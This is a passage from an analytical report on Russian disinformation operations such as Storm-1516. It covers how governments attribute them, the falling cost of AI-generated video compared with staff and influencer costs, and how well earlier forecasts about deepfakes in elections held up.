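The United States made a more specific accusation on 31 December 2024, when the Treasury imposed sanctions on the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organisation founded by the nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin. The Treasury found that the centre "directs and subsidizes the creation and publication of deepfakes" about candidates in the 2024 election, according to The Record. It said that the centre worked with a GRU unit responsible for sabotage and political interference, and that the GRU had paid for an AI server and a network of about 100 fake news sites. GZERO Media reports that the centre built its own server to hide its activity from foreign hosting companies. Lincoln Daily News' *US imposes sanctions on Russian and Iranian groups over disinformation* reports that the sanctions also covered the centre's director, whom officials accused of working closely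 with military intelligence agents.

The Treasury also said the centre had manipulated a video to make "baseless accusations" against a vice-presidential candidate. This sounds like the Walz smear, but GZERO Media notes that officials did not name the candidate. If it was Walz, the finding would connect GRU money to an earlier version of the Talarico script. It would not necessarily contradict Linvill's account of a paid actor, since software can alter an actor's face or voice.

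According to DFRLab, VIGINUM inferred from the sanctions that the centre might be responsible for making and spreading Storm-1516's content. Britain stated the connection outright in December 2025, when it sanctioned the centre for coordinating support for Storm-1516. That month the EU also sanctioned John Mark Dougan, the former police officer behind CopyCop. The Ukrainian Week reports that Russia awarded him a medal the same month for his "fight in the information war". The medal shows that the Russian state approved of his work, but doesn't show that it gave him orders.

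The French government has been more careful about individuals. VIGINUM connects the operation to Dougan and to the circles around Prigozhin and Dugin. It describes Yury Khoroshenky, whom others accuse of financing and coordinating Storm-1516, as a "potential officer" of GRU Unit 29155. France still concluded that the operation met its criteria for foreign digital interference, which do not require proof of who gave the orders.

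Ukrainian intelligence goes furthest in its attribution. According to Meduza's summary of the Bloomberg investigation, it claims that Unit 29155, under Oleg Kushnir, paid for Storm-1516's servers and AI tools, and that Khoroshenky is a GRU officer who coordinates the operation. The Ukrainian Week reports that Khoroshenky also coordinated with a hacker group called Ember Bear. Ukraine may know more about Russian military intelligence than any other country, but it is at war with Russia and gains from exposing it.

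| Claim | Who makes it | What the public has |
|---|---|---|
| The Moscow centre directed and paid for deepfakes and worked with a GRU unit | US Treasury, on the record | The finding, without the intelligence behind it |
| The centre coordinated support for Storm-1516 | British government, on the record | The finding |
| Storm-1516 amounts to foreign digital interference | VIGINUM, on the record | A detailed report on 77 operations |
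| Dougan works with Unit 29155 | The Washington Post | A newspaper report |
| Unit 29155 paid for servers and AI tools | Ukrainian intelligence | Bloomberg's account of the claim |
| Sergei Kiriyenko, a senior Kremlin official, directs Russia's information war against the West | Two unnamed European intelligence officials | Bloomberg's account of what they said |

VSquare, a network of investigative journalists in central Europe, is the source for the claim about Dougan and cites leaked documents that connect him to the GRU. The Insider's *Hidden Bear*, based on a separate collection of hidden data, found that Unit 29155 had its own team of hackers, who tried to destabilise Ukraine before the 2022 invasion. Although the unit is best known for killings and sabotage, the existence of this team makes its involvement in online propaganda more plausible, but doesn't show that the unit runs Storm-1516.

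Several governments have publicly named the centre or its associates, and the American and Ukrainian accounts agree that the GRU paid for AI infrastructure. That makes some GRU support very probable. But the governments may have shared intelligence, so their agreement could rest on fewer sources than it seems to. The public can't tell who chooses the targets, or whether anyone at the GRU approved the Talarico videos before they appeared. Russia has denied interfering in American elections.

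### Mistakes, imitators and contractors

Analysts most easily confuse operations that resemble each other. For example, CivilNet and gnidaproject attributed the same fake Armenian news report to different Russian operations. One of them was wrong, but the mistake did not change the country responsible. Mistaking real citizens for foreign bots is more serious, and many people made that mistake about AfD supporters after the Yandex strikes.

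Someone can also imitate a foreign operation. In December 2018 The New York Times reported on an internal document in which American political operatives described making it look as if Russian bots supported Roy Moore, the Republican candidate in Alabama's 2017 Senate race. One participant headed a company that investigated Russian disinformation, so he knew what journalists and researchers would look for. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics planted clues in their malware that falsely pointed to North Korea, and American prosecutors later charged GRU officers with the attack.

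An imitator of Storm-1516 could find the whistle-blower format in public reports and hire marketing bots to spread the result, but would find it harder to control when the operation's known accounts shared the clip. If a known account shares a clip within minutes of its being posted by a new account with no followers, the known account's owner probably knew the clip was coming, whereas an owner who shares it days later, after it has become popular, may simply have liked the story. Investigators need exact posting times to tell the difference, and platforms have made those harder to collect.

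Apparent motive is weak evidence of who sponsored an operation when the sponsor could be imitating someone else. Alethea argues that Turkey is very unlikely to have sponsored the Doppelgänger posts because they attack Turkey. That inference is reasonable when the technical evidence also points elsewhere, but a sponsor could hide its role by including a few attacks on itself.

Contractors also make it harder to trace a clip to the person who ordered it. The Social Design Agency and Structura are companies, and their services can resemble those of any other supplier. Alethea notes that commercial vendors sell bulk accounts, cloaking redirects and cloned sites, so a shared server may lead only to a supplier with several customers. Anyone could have paid for the marketing bots that reposted the Talarico videos, and an actor hired in St Petersburg may not know who the client is. Even after correctly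 tracing all of these contractors, an investigator still needs a contract, a payment record or a witness to identify the client.

### The interests of those who attribute

Most public attributions come from organisations that gain something by making them. Graphika, Alethea and NewsGuard sell analysis to companies and governments, and they get more publicity from naming Russia than from tracing a campaign to an unidentified marketing firm. Alethea's report mentions that the Doppelgänger campaign began on Vladimir Putin's birthday, which is also the anniversary of the Hamas attack on Israel. The anniversary is enough to explain the date, since the posts were about Israel. The company also warns of a "durable, reusable infrastructure" while acknowledging that individual posts drew little authentic engagement. A monitoring business benefits more from a lasting threat than from one that has already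 failed, though the warning may still be correct.

Similarly, GDI's chatbot study suggests that AI companies could use a regularly updated list of sites to exclude, and GDI compiles such lists.

These interests are a reason to check the evidence, and some attributions are much easier to check than others. Anyone can look up a domain's registration date, so an analyst who doubts Alethea can repeat that part of its work. Only X can fully check an account's sign-up details, and only the US government can read the intelligence behind the Treasury's sanctions. A company also risks its reputation if a rival proves its attribution wrong, while a politician who repeats the attribution risks less.

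Political interests can make attributions stronger or weaker than the evidence justifies. Talarico's campaign benefited from the conclusion that a foreign power was attacking him. Some news outlets then ran headlines presenting the Russian operation as an ally of the Republican Party. YAC News was one of them, but it acknowledges that no published evidence shows contact between Storm-1516 and the Trump campaign or any Republican body.

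A government may also prefer to say nothing. In October 2024, under a Democratic president, US intelligence officials publicly blamed Russia for the smear against Walz within days. In October 2026, when the Trump administration was easing sanctions on Russia, the lawmakers had to request a briefing, and the White House and the Director of National Intelligence did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it.

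## Cost estimates and forecasts of use at scale

Storm-1516 paid an actor to smear Tim Walz in 2024, but used AI instead to smear James Talarico in 2026. Published prices give a rough idea of the savings from using AI. These can be large for each clip, but making clips is often a small part of a campaign's cost.

### Skill, footage, time and money since 2018

In 2018 BuzzFeed needed a video effects professional to supervise the making of its Obama deepfake. ScienceAlert quotes BuzzFeed's media editor, Craig Silverman, who found it reassuring that a really good deepfake still took "skill, processing power, and time".

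The following year, the technology reporter Lee (2019) reported in *I created my own deepfake* that making one took him two weeks and cost $552. He had to collect hours of video of Mark Zuckerberg before he could replace Zuckerberg's face with that of Data, the android from *Star Trek*. The Daily Dot (2019) called the result less than perfect.

By early 2023 Ethan Mollick, a business professor at the University of Pennsylvania, could make a deepfake of himself in eight minutes from one photograph and 60 seconds of his voice, according to WHYY's *It takes a few dollars and 8 minutes to create a deepfake*. His own account, One Useful Thing's *A quick and sobering guide to cloning yourself*, gives the price of the avatar service as $5.99 a month. The double spoke stiffly and its mouth moved oddly, so it was unlikely to fool anyone who knew him. Axios' *How to create your own personal deepfake*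 (2023) described a similar service from HeyGen, which built an avatar from a two-minute video and required no specialised skill. Brice (2024), in *Why a chief security officer spent $20 to create a deepfake*, describes how a software company's security chief made a deepfake of the company's president to warn staff about such fakes.

| | 2018–19 | 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | An effects professional, or two weeks of a reporter's time | None | None for an avatar; some editing for long generated scenes |
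| Material | Hours of video of the target | A photo and a minute of audio, or two minutes of video | None if the person is invented |
| Money | $552 in Lee's test | A few dollars | $6 a month for voice cloning, $29 for avatars, about $0.10 a second for generated scenes |
| Result | Visible flaws unless a professional helped | Stiff, with odd mouth movements | Viewers in the *DF26* test recognised only about half of the fakes |

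Avatar subscriptions have hardly become cheaper. Synthesia's plans started at $30 a month at the time of the Wolf News videos, and HeyGen listed its basic paid plan at $29 in November 2026. But HeyGen's customers can now make videos of up to 30 minutes in 175 languages and dialects. Voice cloning was already cheap in 2024, when a magician imitated Joe Biden for about $1. ElevenLabs includes voice cloning in a plan that costs $6 a month, or $1 for the first month.

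Prices have fallen most steeply for scenes generated from a description. Google charged $0.50 a second for Veo 2 in early 2025, according to Tech.co's *Google’s New AI Video Model Veo 2 Costs 50 Cents a Second*. Its successor, Veo 3, added sound and cost $0.75 a second until Google lowered the price to $0.40 later that year, according to Neowin's *Google Veo 3 and Veo 3 Fast models get a price cut*. Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Bringing speed and strong cost performance to the market*, announced Google's Gemini Omni Flash in June 2026 at $0.10 a second. OpenAI charged the same for its basic Sora 2 model until it shut the service down on 24 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Sora 2* page. Losing that competitor does not seem to have raised Google's price, which Adi (2026), in *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing*, still gave as about $0.10 two months later.

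Openly released models have nearly caught up with commercial ones. The Decoder's *China's MiniMax H3 is the first open model* reports that H3, from the Chinese company MiniMax, ranked first for video editing and second for generating video from text in tests by the independent firm Artificial Analysis. It makes clips of four to 15 seconds with stereo sound. MiniMax did not release the part that produces the highest resolution, so people who run H3 on their own computers get a less sharp picture. LTX, an Israeli developer, offers another open model that generates picture and sound together. People who run these models themselves pay for hardware and electricity instead of a fee per second of video. H3 needs a powerful computer because it has 33 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training.

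Video length is still a technical barrier. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* gives a maximum of 10 seconds per generated video, and ByteDance's closed model Seedance 2.5 can generate 30 seconds. Anyone who wants a one-minute scene has to join several clips and keep the face, clothes and room the same in each. Avatars avoid the problem because the presenter sits in one place and talks.

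### What 1,000 clips would cost

The cost of generating a batch of clips is the number of clips, times the seconds in each, times the attempts needed per usable clip, times the price per second. For 1,000 one-minute clips with five attempts each, that is 1,000 × 60 × 5, or 300,000 seconds of video. At an illustrative price of $0.10 per second, the batch costs $30,000, or $30 per usable clip.

Google's listed price for Omni Flash gives almost the same total, $30,408. The price is $17.50 per million tokens (small units of data). A second of video uses 5,792 tokens, so it costs $0.1014. Other listed prices give very different totals.

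| Model and quality | Price per second | Cost of 300,000 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Omni 1.1 Flash, low-resolution preview | $0.03 | $9,000 |
| Veo 3.1 Lite, 720p | $0.05 | $15,000 |
| Omni Flash, 720p | $0.10 | $30,000 |
| Veo 3.1 Standard, 720p or 1080p | $0.40 | $120,000 |
| Veo 3 before its 2025 price cut | $0.75 | $225,000 |

The preview price comes from TechRepublic's *Google Upgrades Gemini AI Video*. The assumed five attempts are the least certain number in the calculation. At $0.10 a second, a user who needed two attempts for each success would pay $12,000, and one who needed ten would pay $60,000.

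Generating a voice costs far less than generating pictures. ElevenLabs offers about 6,000 minutes of speech for $990 a month, enough for 1,000 one-minute voiceovers with five attempts each. That is about a thirtieth of what the pictures would cost. Price may be one reason Matryoshka so often puts a synthetic voice over real footage.

Staff time is harder to price. Watching 300,000 seconds of video once takes 83 hours, and somebody also has to write the scripts, join the pieces and post the results. If each finished clip takes two hours of work at $20 an hour, wages come to $40,000. The hours and the wage are both guesses, but at that wage labour costs more than generation if a clip takes more than an hour and a half.

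A complete Storm-1516 story takes much more work than the video in it. Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher, told Poynter that "a handful of people" can now fabricate and spread a story in a couple of days, which took the KGB far longer in the 1980s. If a handful means five people and a couple of days means 16 working hours each, the story takes 80 hours and costs $1,600 at the same $20 hourly wage, compared with $30 for the one-minute video.

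Fake accounts cost almost nothing. Most platforms make new users confirm a phone number with a code sent by text message, and dealers sell these confirmations in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a study published in *Science*, tracked the daily price in 197 countries. An average confirmation cost 8 cents for Facebook, 10 cents for X and Instagram, and 11 cents for TikTok, according to Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?*. Confirming 1,000 X accounts would therefore cost $100. Regulation seems to affect prices. The University of Cambridge attributes high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo identification.

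Fake views are cheap too. The website of the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, which publishes the price data, cites an earlier NATO-affiliated study in which €10 bought 90,000 fake views. At that price, 10,000 fake views for each of 1,000 clips would cost about €1,100, or roughly $1,300. The study dates from 2022–23 and the price may have changed since, but it would have to rise more than twentyfold to match the cost of generating the clips.

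Hiring people with real followers costs more. In a CNN investigation carried by the American television station KRDO, an influencer known as AlphaFox said a pro-Russian activist in Australia had paid him $100 to post a staged video about voter fraud in Georgia just before the 2024 election. He had taken the same fee about ten times before. Fortune (2024) reports that another influencer's contract with Tenet Media, an American company, was worth $400,000 a month plus a $100,000 signing bonus. According to US prosecutors, employees of the Russian state broadcaster RT secretly funded the company. One month's fee under that contract would pay for generating more than 13,000 of the one-minute clips.

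The table combines these items for three hypothetical campaigns of 1,000 one-minute clips each. The estimates use $20 an hour for staff time and AlphaFox's rate for influencers.

| Item | Mostly automated, no influencers | Staffed, influencers paid for one clip in ten | Staffed, influencers paid for every clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation at $0.10 a second | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Staff time | $2,000 (six minutes a clip) | $40,000 (two hours a clip) | $40,000 (two hours a clip) |
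| Confirming 1,000 X accounts | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 10,000 fake views per clip | $1,300 | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| Influencers' posts | $0 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $33,400 | $81,400 | $171,400 |

Video generation is the main cost only when a campaign has hardly any staff and pays nobody to post. With ordinary staffing, wages are the largest cost, and if the operators pay an influencer for every clip, those payments exceed all other costs combined. In that case, making video generation free would reduce the total by only about 18%. The estimates leave out rent, managers, software development, fake websites and replacements for accounts that platforms remove. Most of these costs, if included, would further reduce generation's share of the total.

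A government with a large propaganda budget could have afforded any of these campaigns at 2025 prices. Cheaper generation matters more to those with little money, such as a local political group or someone seeking advertising income.

### Mass production for advertising money

Channels that seem to exist to earn advertising income already publish synthetic political video in bulk. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (March 2026) describes 26 connected channels in English and Russian that imitated news programmes about the war in Ukraine. Most of their videos had synthetic narration, and five channels used AI-generated newsreaders. The channels copied one another's videos and changed subject together, from Armenia and Azerbaijan to Ukraine and then, in some cases, to Iran.

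Many of the videos mixed invented events into summaries of real news. On 2 January 2026, for example, a channel called Expert News falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed Mykolaiv's port. The makers did little checking, and on at least one channel they left a chatbot's suggestions for further edits in the video descriptions.

The channels had 1.97 million subscribers and more than 1.8 billion lifetime views, over a billion of them on one channel. These totals may overstate the audience for synthetic video because they include views of anything the channels published earlier. Some channels were years old, and DFRLab suspects they were turned into content farms in 2025. DFRLab saw advertisements on the channels' videos but could not establish whether the channels received advertising revenue.

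Similar producers also cover American politics. Tani's Semafor investigation, *The AI ‘news’ accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* (2026), describes YouTube accounts that publish false stories about businesses fleeing states run by Democrats. In January, Donald Trump posted two of one account's clips, which claimed that Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California. California Governor Gavin Newsom's office says it has since worked with YouTube to identify more than 700 accounts, which the company removed.

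Several of these accounts attracted viewers. A New York Reports video about the bank Wells Fargo supposedly leaving California had nearly 300,000 views and 1,300 comments. The account first used an AI avatar, then switched to what sounded like a human narrator over AI-enhanced stock pictures. Its owner did not explain the change, but YouTube had recently tightened its rules on earning money from AI presenters who discuss sensitive topics. YouTube removed the account and several like it after Semafor asked about them.

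Neither investigation identified a government or political sponsor, so these networks aren't documented influence operations. They do show that a few people can keep producing large amounts of synthetic political video when each clip costs little, even if most clips fail. An influence operation could use the same method without needing advertising income, and could also buy an established channel with its subscribers.

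### Would a larger supply change anything?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation Reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They wrote that false stories were already plentiful, but most people saw few of them because they did not want them, and the small minority who did could already find as many as they liked. They also argued that better-looking fakes would add little, because people judge a claim largely by its source and by whether it fits what they already believe. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise argued that cheapfakes already suffice.

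Much of the evidence since then supports them. AI tools greatly increased Matryoshka's output, yet Correctiv found that hardly anyone saw its German posts in 2026. Storm-1516 still works to find trusted messengers. Lawfare traced how one of its fake videos reached a large American audience. A pro-Russian X account that regularly shared the operation's stories gave the video nearly 100,000 views, and 26 minutes later a more influential account posted it. Russia uses influencers, Lawfare argues, "because they are trusted", and a cheaper video generator doesn't produce that trust.

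The YouTube channels drew large audiences with synthetic material, but they may not be a counterexample, because they may have been supplying something viewers already wanted. Tani notes that conservative media have long produced human-made stories about the decline of Democratic states. If someone watches an AI version instead of a human-made one with the same message, synthetic views rise but that person's exposure to the message stays the same. Researchers would need to know what the viewers watched before the channels appeared, which the view counts don't show.

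People who worry about supply reply that an operation can succeed even if nearly all of its attempts fail. *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (Oremus and Jiménez, 2025) describes an analysis of 135 Matryoshka posts. Bots did most of the sharing for all but one. The exception, a fake news video about the US Agency for International Development, reached a huge audience when Elon Musk reposted it. Experts quoted in the article thought this one success probably made the whole campaign worthwhile for its sponsors.

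At $70 a clip for generation and staff time, 135 one-minute clips would cost $9,450. The monthly fee in the Tenet contract would pay for 42 such batches. If one clip in every 135 succeeded, 1,000 clips would produce about seven successes.

That projection is very uncertain because it depends on one success in 135 attempts. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 5,000 to one in 25. The rate might also fall as output grows, because Musk can repost only a limited number of videos, and influencers who have been embarrassed by one fake may check the next one more carefully. To find out, researchers could count how many of an operation's clips spread beyond its own bots each year and compare that number with its output. If output quadrupled and successes did not, the demand-side argument would look much stronger.

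AI could also help operations reach groups too small to justify human writers and actors. An avatar service now offers more languages than almost any propaganda department could staff, and in 2026 Storm-1516 dubbed local news broadcasts in Ohio and Maine. Small audiences can matter in local elections, where a few hundred votes may decide the result and few journalists are available to check a story. But operators have often ignored this opportunity so far. Matryoshka wrote nearly all its posts about German elections in English, although translation would have cost almost nothing. Simon and colleagues also doubted that personalised messages persuade much better than general ones, and the Dutch experiment on microtargeted deepfakes gave no good reason to think otherwise.

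Accounts run by AI may be a more important change than cheaper video, because they could reduce the labour that makes up most of a staffed campaign's budget. Gordon (2026), in *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections*, reports that most pro-Kremlin bots are now chatbots programmed with the Kremlin's narratives, and that Russia creates them by the thousand. The Internet Research Agency had to pay people to write its posts. Video production is also becoming easier to automate. Developers can now build video generation into their own apps, according to *Google pairs Nano Banana update with video API*.

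An operation can run thousands of automated accounts and still fail to attract an audience. The Doppelgänger accounts that Alethea exposed drew little genuine engagement, though they only quoted other posts. Chatbots that hold conversations over several months might win more trust, but the field experiment on stealth AI persuasion gives reason to doubt that they would change many political views.

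The clips could burden fact-checkers even if most viewers never see them. A new fake takes an operator a few minutes and $30, while exposing it may take a day of telephone calls, as it did with the accusation against Talarico. Matryoshka exploits this imbalance by emailing newsrooms. Fact-checkers don't have to answer every clip, but they can't easily tell early enough which one will spread. The USAID video probably looked much like the other 134 until Musk shared it, and by then a correction was already late.

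Both sides expect most clips to fail, and both accept that success depends on a trusted person passing a clip on. They disagree about whether sending influential people many more clips will lead them to share many more, and no published study has measured this.

### Forecasts before 2024 and what followed

Predictions about cost have been fairly accurate. In a post (reproduced by getAbstract) accompanying BuzzFeed's 2018 Obama video, Silverman warned that deepfakes would become "easier, cheaper, and more ubiquitous" faster than people expected. Five years later, Mollick made a deepfake of himself in eight minutes. Many people had heard the warning by then, since the BuzzFeed video had over 4.8 million views by September 2018, according to Fortune's *How Faking Videos Became Easy* (2018).

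Predictions about elections were less accurate. Tani recalls that before the 2024 American election, academics and other observers feared that imitations of politicians would cause chaos. He considers those fears "largely overblown" and thinks podcasts and other new media did far more to shape the contest. Kapoor and Narayanan's review and the experience of Taiwan's fact-checkers support him.

Russia interfered in the 2024 US election, but some of its most successful videos did not use deepfakes. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russian influence network produces videos falsely depicting 2024 election fraud* describes two from the last days of the campaign. One showed someone destroying postal ballots for Trump in Pennsylvania, and the other, which AlphaFox posted, showed supposed Haitian immigrants boasting that they would vote more than once in Georgia. Both were staged, and they drew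 hundreds of thousands of views. Forecasters correctly expected foreign fabrications but overestimated how much these would depend on AI.

In January 2023, specialists from Georgetown, OpenAI and Stanford predicted larger campaigns and more persuasive material. The prediction of greater volume looked much better by the 2026 midterms, as Storm-1516 was producing stories at twice its earlier rate by the beginning of that year. Experiments on viewers give less support to the prediction about persuasiveness. The Talarico accusation came closer to what people had feared in 2024, but the man it impersonated exposed it the next day, and nobody has measured its effect on the vote.

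These outcomes don't show which forecasters understood the problem best. Few of the warnings gave a number or a date, so it is hard to say how many deceptive clips would have proved them right. Some warnings may have helped prevent what they predicted, as Ukraine's early warning about a fake surrender perhaps did in 2022. The sceptics' success in 2024 came before convincing scenes with sound could be generated for $0.10 a second. Their central claim was about influence, which none of the counts from 2026 measures.

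Forecasts that focused on covert deception also missed much of what Americans saw. In 2026, political advertisers openly spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than a thousand times the cost of the most expensive campaign in the example above. Others posted large amounts of invented news about store closures on YouTube, apparently to make money.
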